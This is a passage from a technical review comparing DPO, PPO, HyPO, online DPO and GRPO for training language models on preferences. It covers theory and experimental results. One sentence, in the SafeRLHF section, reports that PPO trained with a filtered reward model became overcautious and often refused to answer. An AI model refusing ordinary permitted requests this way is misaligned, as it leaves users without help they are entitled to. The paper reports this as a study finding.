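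The theorems describe the worst case, and training that starts from the reference policy may never reach the bad solutions. Language models also give every response some probability, so the penalty is large but finite. The guarantee for reward-model training can also be very weak. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, it allows a KL divergence of 20. A policy with that divergence can make a response more than $e^{40}$ times as likely as before. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors can grow exponentially in this way.

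A model that can generalise also doesn't need data covering every response. In one simulation, Song and colleagues described 100 responses by 16 shared features and trained a model with DPO on preferences among only 50 of them. DPO still raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50. When they treated each response as unrelated to the others, DPO raised the probability of unseen responses on average, regardless of their quality.

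### HyPO: fresh responses with no labels

If DPO's weakness is an uncontrolled KL divergence, fresh responses should help without any scores. Song and colleagues tested this with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Each HyPO update computes the first loss term from a batch of stored preference pairs. For the second term, the current policy generates new responses, and the training code compares their probabilities under the current and reference policies. HyPO needs no reward model or value function.

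On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO won more often than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy:

| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Unlabelled responses therefore helped, but both methods used $\beta = 0.05$, and DPO with a larger $\beta$ might have had some of the same effect. Generating text also slowed training, which took four to five hours for HyPO and one to two for DPO.

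In a second experiment, which used Llama 3 8B as a general chatbot, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. That version of HyPO also penalised long responses, so the KL term may not be the only cause of the improvement.

HyPO still won less often than PPO on summaries. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage may not be the whole explanation, and suggest that a separate reward model might generalise better.

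An extra term in the training objective can also help rule out the bad policies, without fresh responses. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to DPO that rewards the policy for giving high probability to responses from a baseline policy, which can be the source of the stored data. In the Paris example, this term favours the best policy over the one that recommends the beach, because the beach policy gives both known answers a tenth of the probability. Chen and colleagues prove error bounds for this method on a fixed dataset. SLiC's imitation term has a similar effect.

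### When the two routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues first prove when reinforcement learning with a reward model should match direct training. Every policy defines an implicit reward. Suppose that the reward model can represent those rewards and no others, and that every stage of training finds the best solution. Reward modelling and direct training then fit the same choices with the same set of functions, so they find the same reward. Reinforcement learning turns that reward into its best policy, which is the one direct training has already found. If the loss includes a reference policy, the proof also requires the set of available policies to contain the best-fitting ones overall.

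This holds for any dataset, however narrow. It seems to contradict the coverage theorems because they assume a limit on the reward model's scores but no similar limit on DPO's implicit reward. Without that limit, a reward model trained on the stored pairs in the Paris example could also give the beach an enormous score. Song and colleagues justify the limit by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise scores during reinforcement learning.

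Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, ask what happens when one of the models can't represent what it needs to. The earlier example of a reward model that can only multiply length by a weight illustrates their results. B has a true reward of 1, while A, which is shorter, and C, which is longer, have 0, so the reference policy's average reward is 0.30. A limited policy can likewise only shift probability towards longer or shorter responses. With unlimited labels on the reference policy's pairs and $\beta = 0.1$, the average true rewards are:

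| What is limited | Reward-model training | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the policy | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Only the reward model | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In the second row, fresh responses help without new judgements. The reference policy's pairs again make length look desirable, so DPO produces a limited policy that writes C 76% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the limited policy and scores them. It stops favouring length once the extra C responses lower the overall score more than the extra B responses raise it.

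Shi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, reward-model training is never worse than DPO if only the policy is limited, and never better if only the reward model is limited. If both are limited in the same way, the two methods perform equally well. If the limits differ, either method can perform better.

Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO with new labels from the original judge. In the example, this would raise the limited policy's average reward from 0.16 to about 0.32. But they construct another case with a limited policy in which online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO.

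Their experiments with GPT-2 Large followed the same pattern. Reward-model training did better than online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and weakening the reward model reversed the result. In the first experiment, the reward model was the same model that defined the true reward, so it made no errors.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Differences in what the models can represent don't obviously explain Swamy and colleagues' own result, since their reward model and policy had nearly the same architecture. Their explanation is about how much data each needs. A reward model only has to judge a finished response. A policy has to choose every token according to how all the possible continuations would turn out. In the simplest case, with $\beta = 1$ and no reference policy, the value of a partial response $y_{\leq t}$ is

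$$Q(x, y_{\leq t}) = \log \sum_{y \,\text{ that begins with }\, y_{\leq t}} \exp\big(r(x,y)\big)$$

and the policy picks its next token according to these values. Even a simple reward $r$ can produce a complicated $Q$. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a maze. To judge a route, one only has to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find a route one has to know which way to turn at every junction.

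Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, a modest dataset may be enough to learn it but not enough to learn the best policy directly. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy for the learned reward, which takes computation but no more preference data. The two stages search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues call the difference in difficulty between learning the reward and learning the policy a generation-verification gap.

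Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for two-token responses when the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$ once $n$ is large. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, the first quantity is about 14 times smaller than the second. DPO doesn't get the same benefit because the value of the first token depends on the reference policy's probabilities as well as the reward, so it can depend on all the features.

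However, the faster rate requires a search over possible sets of features, which is usually impractical. For a practical estimator, the proven error bound is proportional to $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower limit on DPO's error applies once there are about $d^2$ pairs, or a million in this example. With that many pairs, the practical estimator's bound is 0.008 and DPO's lower limit is 0.001, so the theorem doesn't show that the practical estimator is more accurate than DPO.

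### Testing the explanation

Swamy and colleagues tried to rule out several alternative explanations. The win rates here come from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and are for the 1.4-billion-parameter model unless stated otherwise.

A second pass over the dataset raised DPO's win rate only from 49.7% to 52.2%, while a round of training on the DPO policy's own responses, ranked by the reward model, raised it to 59.3%. Extra training alone therefore doesn't explain the larger gain.

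Nearly tripling the number of prompts used to generate new responses raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%, and from 60.8% to 61.2% for a model twice the size. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that new responses make the solution easier to compute, like extra numbers in a Sudoku. If that were so, more new responses should help more.

The reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. On held-out pairs, it gave the human choice a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for DPO. It was also better at picking the best of up to 25 new summaries. Swamy and colleagues think this difference needs explaining, because both models started from the same weights and learned from the same data. Their account explains it if a reward is easier to learn than a policy.

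They also found that a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters chose among summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy almost as well as a reward model of the same size as the policy.

The most direct tests removed the difference in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. In one, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which take little planning. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular hidden summary written by a human. Judging by this score requires knowing the hidden summary, and a model that knew it could copy it.

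| Task | Offline DPO | After a further round on new responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, win rate | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Two-word summaries, win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| Ordinary summaries, ROUGE-L score | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The advantage almost disappeared in both cases, as the explanation predicts, but other explanations predict the same result. There are far fewer two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so a dataset can cover them better. And a reward model that can't see the hidden summary probably gives unreliable ROUGE-L scores, and training on those would help little whether or not writing is harder than judging.

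### Where the two explanations disagree

The coverage account applies only if the reward model's scores stay within limits and DPO ends up with one of the bad policies that fit its data. The other account applies only if the reward is simpler than the best policy, the network learns simple functions sooner than complex ones, and reinforcement learning works well enough to make use of the learned reward. All of these conditions could hold at once, but the two accounts make different predictions.

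Coverage does not seem to be the whole explanation, since HyPO controls the KL divergence but closed only part of the gap. Swamy and colleagues add that some methods do well with no reference policy, and that their offline and online runs used the same penalty.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because DPO's penalty works only on the responses in its data. The original dataset came from various other policies, while the new pairs came from the policy being trained. In another experiment, the SFT model wrote the offline pairs too, and GPT-4o labelled them. Offline DPO then reached 56.8%, and DPO on the SFT model's responses with the reward model's labels reached 58.8%. The gap shrank from 6.4 percentage points to 2.0, which suggests that the response source accounted for much of it. Swamy and colleagues emphasise a third run, which reached 65.2%, but that run added a second round of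 training to offline DPO and also moved the anchor.

The accounts also differ on what more data should do. If writing is merely harder to learn than judging, enough preference pairs should close the gap. A gap due to poor coverage could persist, because extra pairs of the same kind don't help with responses that never appear in them. When Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the dataset, the online advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They conclude that even the full dataset, about 93,000 pairs, is far too small to determine the best policy, but the result fits the coverage account at least as well. Shi and colleagues found that a reward model's advantage over DPO's implicit reward grew as they cut the data from 9,000 pairs to 1,000, which favours the difficulty account.

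Neither account explains why the order of the responses mattered when Tang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from an online run. Yet Swamy and colleagues' policies improved with responses sampled only once, before each round of training. Fresh responses therefore seem to help in more than one way. These theorems don't explain the effect of timing, because they compare the policies at the end of training and not the steps that lead to them.

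## What comparisons of PPO and DPO measured

New responses can raise a policy's score even when the loss stays the same, as they did in Swamy and colleagues' experiments, where both runs used DPO. Most comparisons of PPO with DPO change the responses and the loss together. The usual argument from such a comparison runs as follows:

1. PPO and DPO start from the same model and the same preference data.
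2. One of them produces a policy that scores higher.
3. The two runs differ only in their algorithm.
4. So the algorithm behind the higher score is better.

In the standard setup, PPO and DPO runs differ in more than their algorithm, although comparisons usually assume otherwise without saying so. DPO trains on the dataset's responses with their original labels. PPO uses the dataset only to fit a reward model, then trains on responses that the current policy writes and the reward model scores. Both methods start from the same human judgements, but they differ in where the responses come from, what labels them, and how often they are refreshed.

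A run of online DPO can separate these differences from the algorithm if it uses PPO's response source, reward model and refresh interval. Nothing in the loss prevents this, and Lambert notes that every direct method can learn from a reward model or an automatic check. If $S$ is the evaluation score, then

$$S_{\mathrm{PPO}} - S_{\mathrm{offline\,DPO}} = \underbrace{\big(S_{\mathrm{online\,DPO}} - S_{\mathrm{offline\,DPO}}\big)}_{\text{responses and labels}} + \underbrace{\big(S_{\mathrm{PPO}} - S_{\mathrm{online\,DPO}}\big)}_{\text{algorithm}}$$

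Comparing PPO only with offline DPO measures the combined effect of training on online responses and changing the training method, and these two effects can have opposite signs. On AlpacaEval, for example, Lanchantin and colleagues' GRPO run scored 22 points above offline DPO but 8 points below online DPO.

### The original DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO or a substitute on three tasks. DPO's data never changed during training, while PPO sampled new responses for every batch:

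| Task | DPO's responses | DPO's labels | PPO's responses | PPO's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Reference policy | Sentiment classifier | Current policy | Fixed reward model, or the classifier itself |
| Reddit summaries | A similar SFT model | People | Current policy | Fixed reward model |
| Dialogue | An unknown large model | People | No PPO run of their own | – |

In the film-review task, GPT-2 Large had to continue the opening of a review with positive text. A sentiment classifier defined the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could plot reward against KL divergence from the reference policy. Across 22 runs with different settings, DPO gave the best trade-off between high reward and low divergence. It beat PPO even when PPO received the classifier's scores.

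In that version, PPO had fresh responses and a perfect labeller, so it should have had the advantage. It directly optimised the reward minus a KL penalty, and no method can exceed the maximum of that objective, so PPO must have stopped short of it. The result is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise, but a better-tuned PPO might have closed the gap.

For summarisation, both methods started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. Human raters chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58% of the time. When the two policies summarised news articles without further training, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

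DPO won here even though it learned from fixed responses and PPO also trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues add that they hardly tuned DPO's $\beta$. But the comparison still depends on how good the PPO run was, and PPO's output got much worse at high sampling temperatures.

For dialogue, the researchers couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which a public PPO model beat an untuned 2.8-billion-parameter model. So they compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling instead, in which a fine-tuned model writes 128 responses and a reward model picks one, and DPO did about as well. The researchers call this baseline a rough proxy for PPO, but it involves no training on the reward model's scores, so the dialogue result doesn't compare the two algorithms.

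### A response that the data leaves out

A year later, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They first argue that any policy PPO can find, using a reward model that fits the data as well as possible, also minimises DPO's loss. DPO's loss, however, has other solutions that PPO can't reach. Their example has three possible responses and a dataset with a single pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

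| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One solution for DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The example of the nonexistent beach at Montmartre shows the same weakness. If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, DPO's loss is $\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$. The loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero, so the policy can give the remaining probability to $y_3$. PPO's KL penalty prevents this.

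The example relies on a reference probability of exactly zero, but a language model gives every response some probability. Suppose the reference policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest equally between the other responses. The policy in the middle row then has a KL divergence of about 3.9, so its penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ is only 0.39 units of reward. The reward model was not trained on $y_3$, so it may give $y_3$ a score high enough to outweigh this penalty, in which case PPO would favour $y_3$ too.

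If every probability is positive, any policy that fits the preference pairs under DPO is also the best policy for its own implicit reward, and that reward fits the pairs equally well. PPO therefore has at least as many possible solutions as DPO, unless the reward model's scores are limited, as Song and colleagues assume.

But the objection doesn't solve DPO's problem. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single best policy if every response has a positive probability under both the reference policy and the distribution that supplies the pairs. In the example, $y_3$ has zero probability under both. Raising its reference probability to 0.01 would still leave it out of the pairs, so DPO's loss still wouldn't distinguish the good policy from the bad one.

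Xu, Fu and colleagues also trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such responses low. The fault can therefore appear in training even when the reference probability is above zero, at least at this small scale.

### Bringing DPO and its data closer together

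Their experiments with real preferences used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu, Fu and colleagues preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They trained Llama 2 7B in several ways:

| Run | Response source | Labeller | Refresh interval | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
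| DPO | Dataset | People | Never | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra SFT | Dataset | People | Never | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Iterative DPO, one round | SFT model | Reward model | One round | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | Latest copy | Reward model | One round | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | Current policy | Reward model | One batch | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after extra SFT | Current policy | Reward model | One batch | 4.47 | 99.6% |

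The extra supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's safe responses, which brought the starting model closer to the data. DPO's safety rate rose by 16 percentage points while PPO's barely changed, so Xu, Fu and colleagues conclude that distribution shift affects DPO more. However, PPO's safety rate was already 99.5% and had almost no room to improve. On helpfulness, the same fine-tuning raised PPO's score by 2.8 and DPO's by 2.6.

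Iterative DPO caught up with PPO on safety after two rounds but stayed far behind on helpfulness. It replaced the dataset's responses with the model's own, replaced the human labels with a reward model's, and updated the reference model after each round, so the improvement in safety can't be attributed to any one of these changes. The remaining gap in helpfulness can't be attributed to the algorithm alone either, because PPO still generated new responses much more often.

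The choice of training pairs also had a large effect. After the extra fine-tuning, the researchers removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and DPO's helpfulness rose to 2.46, above that of the first PPO run, with a safety rate of 80.8%. When they also removed pairs in which both responses were safe, the safety rate rose to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell to −2.86 because every remaining pair taught the model only about safety. The paper's main results for Llama 2 compare this last DPO run with the first PPO run. PPO also became overcautious and often refused to answer when its reward model learned from pairs filtered the same way, so part of the reported gap in helpfulness may come from the filtering.

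On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average score from a separate reward model was 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO. Iterative training closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 also compared responses to 100 prompts. PPO won 42 and lost 30 against DPO, and won 36 and lost 28 against iterative DPO. Both margins could be due to chance.

The largest differences came from programming, where test cases labelled the responses for both methods. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the table shows how often a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved a problem within five attempts:

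| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

PPO and DPO used the same labeller but different responses. PPO trained on the current policy's programs over 16 passes through the prompts. For DPO, the starting model wrote five programs per problem, and if none was correct, a solution from the dataset became the winner. These pairs compare another author's correct program with the model's own incorrect one, so the model can learn to tell the authors apart instead of how to solve the problem. DPO also made only one pass, because it had made the model worse.

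On CodeContests, a harder benchmark, a model trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset solved none of the test problems. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%, the SFT model 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. This DPO recipe clearly failed, but a further experiment on APPS shows how much DPO's starting point mattered. With a 13-billion-parameter model, starting from the SFT model instead of the pretrained one raised DPO's average score from 0.24% to 12.8%, and PPO's from 13.8% to 15.1%.

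*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) interprets the iterative runs as evidence that offline training is only part of DPO's problem, and credits PPO with better use of information about individual tokens. That may be right, but these runs can't confirm it, because PPO's responses were at most a few updates old, while iterative DPO's could be up to a full round old.

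### The same labels with and without new responses

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made the most careful of the three comparisons. They started both methods from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, and used five preference datasets. For each one, DPO trained on the pairs, while PPO used a 13-billion-parameter reward model fitted to the same pairs and the same prompts. PPO's policy wrote new responses before every update, and DPO's data never changed. The scores are averages over six categories of benchmark:

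| Dataset | DPO's responses | Original labels | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | People | Users' votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | Various models | People | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | Anthropic's models | People | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Various models | Language model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 17 models | GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO in all five comparisons, by an average of 0.7 points, which was statistically significant. Ivison and colleagues describe the data as exactly the same for both methods, but add in a footnote that PPO also used responses generated during training. Since the methods shared only the labelled data, the result measures the joint effect of PPO's algorithm and the newly generated responses.

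The difference between PPO and DPO varied widely by skill. PPO did better at coding on every dataset, by 2.9 points on average. It averaged 1.3 points higher on reasoning and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. It also averaged 2.3 points higher on safety, but almost all of that gain came from Chatbot Arena, where DPO had made the model much less safe. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by less than a point.

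One test kept the PPO algorithm the same but trained on older responses. When the policy wrote enough responses for eight updates at a time, its average score on UltraFeedback fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0. Fresh responses may therefore account for most of PPO's lead, but differences of half a point may also be noise, since the setup that scored 61.7 here scored 62.2 in the main comparison.

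The choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

### Compute, tuning and reward-model size

Even a comparison with the same responses and labels can favour the method that receives more resources. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, DPO took 9 hours, while PPO took three days plus about 10 hours to train its reward model, roughly nine times as long in total. Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time. Generating eight updates' worth of responses at once cut a PPO run from 60 hours to 12, so most of the longer run's time went to getting responses from a more recent version of the policy.

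Both methods were tuned in pilot experiments, DPO over three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates, and PPO over four values of $\beta$ and several batch sizes. DPO then made three passes over the data and PPO made one, because longer PPO training didn't help and sometimes collapsed. Using the same number of passes for both would have been no fairer, since their best settings differed.

How much tuning can matter is clearest in Xu, Fu and colleagues' work on PPO. On introductory APPS problems, their 34-billion-parameter model scored 18.0% with a basic version of PPO, well below the SFT model's 38.6%. They then made three changes in turn:

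- Putting each batch's advantages, the measures of how much better than expected its responses did, on a common scale raised the score to 38.1%.
- Larger batches raised it to 42.3%.
- Letting the reference policy slowly follow the current one raised it to 44.4%.

Iterative DPO scored 34.2% on the same problems, 16 points above the basic version of PPO but 10 points below PPO with all three changes, so which method won depended on whether PPO included those changes. The paper also reports trying different batch sizes for DPO and a few values of $\beta$ for both methods, but it describes no comparable search for ways to improve DPO. The slowly moving reference policy also changes the penalty, and BPO's results suggest that DPO could benefit from a similar change.

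PPO also uses a reward model, which offline DPO doesn't have. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one and weakened the KL penalty, their 13-billion-parameter policy's average score on UltraFeedback rose from 62.2 to 62.8. These changes accounted for a third of their best recipe's 1.8-point lead over DPO. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, they accounted for 0.9 of a 1.7-point lead. Most of the 13-billion-parameter policy's gain came from school maths problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

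A larger reward model may learn more from the same labels or add knowledge from its own pretraining. Online DPO could use the same reward model, so the benefit of a larger one isn't specific to the PPO algorithm.

### Fresh responses for both methods

*DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes another reward-model method, says a fair comparison with PPO requires the same reward model, the same distribution of prompts and the same budget for generating responses. It acknowledges that its own benchmark against DPO doesn't meet this standard, because DPO uses no reward model. The comparison in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) is called controlled but doesn't meet the standard either. It uses the same four starting models for both methods, but GRPO learns from scores of its own new responses, while DPO learns from preference pairs.

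The closest match among recent experiments is Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison of online DPO with GRPO. Both methods used fresh responses and the same labeller, but the result applies to PPO only indirectly because GRPO is a different method.

Online DPO and GRPO scored less than one percentage point apart on all three maths benchmarks, which is within the margin of error. On open-ended requests, online DPO was ahead in three of the four combinations of benchmark and judge, and GRPO was ahead in the fourth. The experiments cover only one starting model.

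One remaining difference was that GRPO learned from every response in a group, while DPO learned from only two. For open-ended requests, DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and for maths it used one correct and one incorrect answer chosen at random. To test whether this difference mattered on maths, Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and averaged the DPO losses, but the results hardly changed. Adding GRPO's loss to this version made no substantial difference either.

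A theorem in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) helps explain why the methods can perform so similarly. Suppose a group of $K$ responses contains $m$ correct and $n$ incorrect ones. Without PPO's limit on the size of the change, GRPO's update follows

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar{g}_{\mathrm{correct}} - \bar{g}_{\mathrm{incorrect}}\big)$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient of the responses' log-probabilities. For each pair, this update raises the probability of the correct response and lowers that of the incorrect one, as DPO's update does. The two methods differ only in how much weight they give each pair.

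Those weights still matter. GRPO's depend on the rest of the group, while DPO's depend only on the implicit rewards of the two responses in the pair. In a GRPO group of eight responses, the factor in front is 0.50 if four are correct and 0.33 if only one is. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example with rewards that aren't just right or wrong. Two responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 differ by 2.0 in GRPO's scaled scores if they form the whole group, but by only 0.89 if the group also contains responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2. No method equivalent to DPO can treat a pair differently depending on the other responses in its group.

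Studies that compare online DPO with reward-model training don't agree on a winner either. Guo and colleagues found that online DPO beat RLAIF with the same reward model, whereas PPO did best in Noukhovitch and colleagues' small summarisation runs when the responses were fresh. Shi and colleagues construct a theoretical case in which online DPO produces a better policy than reward-model training or offline DPO, which do equally well. In their analysis, however, online DPO gets new labels from the original judge.

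The choice of loss can still matter when responses are fresh. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which imitates correct responses and ignores incorrect ones, has had mixed results in experiments. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a method of this kind was competitive with GRPO and PPO on reasoning tasks, and that GRPO's main advantage came from discarding prompts for which every response was wrong.

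*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports a larger gap on an artificial counting task. With the same prompts and automatic check, GRPO scored 10.9 percentage points higher than rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Repeating the sampling over three rounds recovered 3.2 of those points, or about 30%. The experiment used one 4-billion-parameter model, and GRPO refreshes its responses far more than three times. The experiment also did not test DPO, which learns from both the better and the worse response, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning does not learn from the worse one.

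### Is fresh sampling part of PPO?

One could argue that the original comparisons are fair as they stand. PPO estimates its gradient from the policy's own responses, so training it on a fixed dataset would remove a defining part of the method. DPO's main attraction is that it needs no sampling during training. Removing both features might leave us comparing two methods that nobody wants to use.

This is a good argument against forcing PPO to use stored responses, but a weaker one against giving DPO fresh responses, since that doesn't change PPO. Online DPO also resembles what some developers do in practice. In *Lecture 6* of a 2026 course, Lambert lists Liquid AI's LFM2 among recent models whose developers used a form of DPO on semi-online data. If PPO's advantage comes from fresh sampling, other methods that sample fresh responses can have the same advantage.

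Whether the match is useful depends on the decision. A developer who has 60,000 labelled pairs and must choose between ordinary DPO and PPO with a reward model can use Ivison and colleagues' results directly. They found that PPO scored about 0.7 points higher on average but took roughly nine times as long to train on UltraFeedback. The developer doesn't need to know which part of the recipe produced the gain to make this choice.

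A developer who already has a system that samples and scores new responses has a different choice to make between two losses for the same data. Neither the 0.7-point difference that Ivison and colleagues found nor the gaps that Xu, Fu and colleagues found can settle that choice. Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison is much more relevant, and it gives little reason to expect a large difference on maths. The better loss may also depend on how often the responses are refreshed, since Noukhovitch and colleagues found that PPO deteriorated faster than online DPO as responses aged.

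Lambert's 2026 assessment of DPO covers whole training recipes. He says it can produce a solid model but not the best one, and suggests that most labs have the engineering resources to use methods with higher peak performance. He still finds it useful in recipes like the one for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI trained on data from many teacher models. He also thinks the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.
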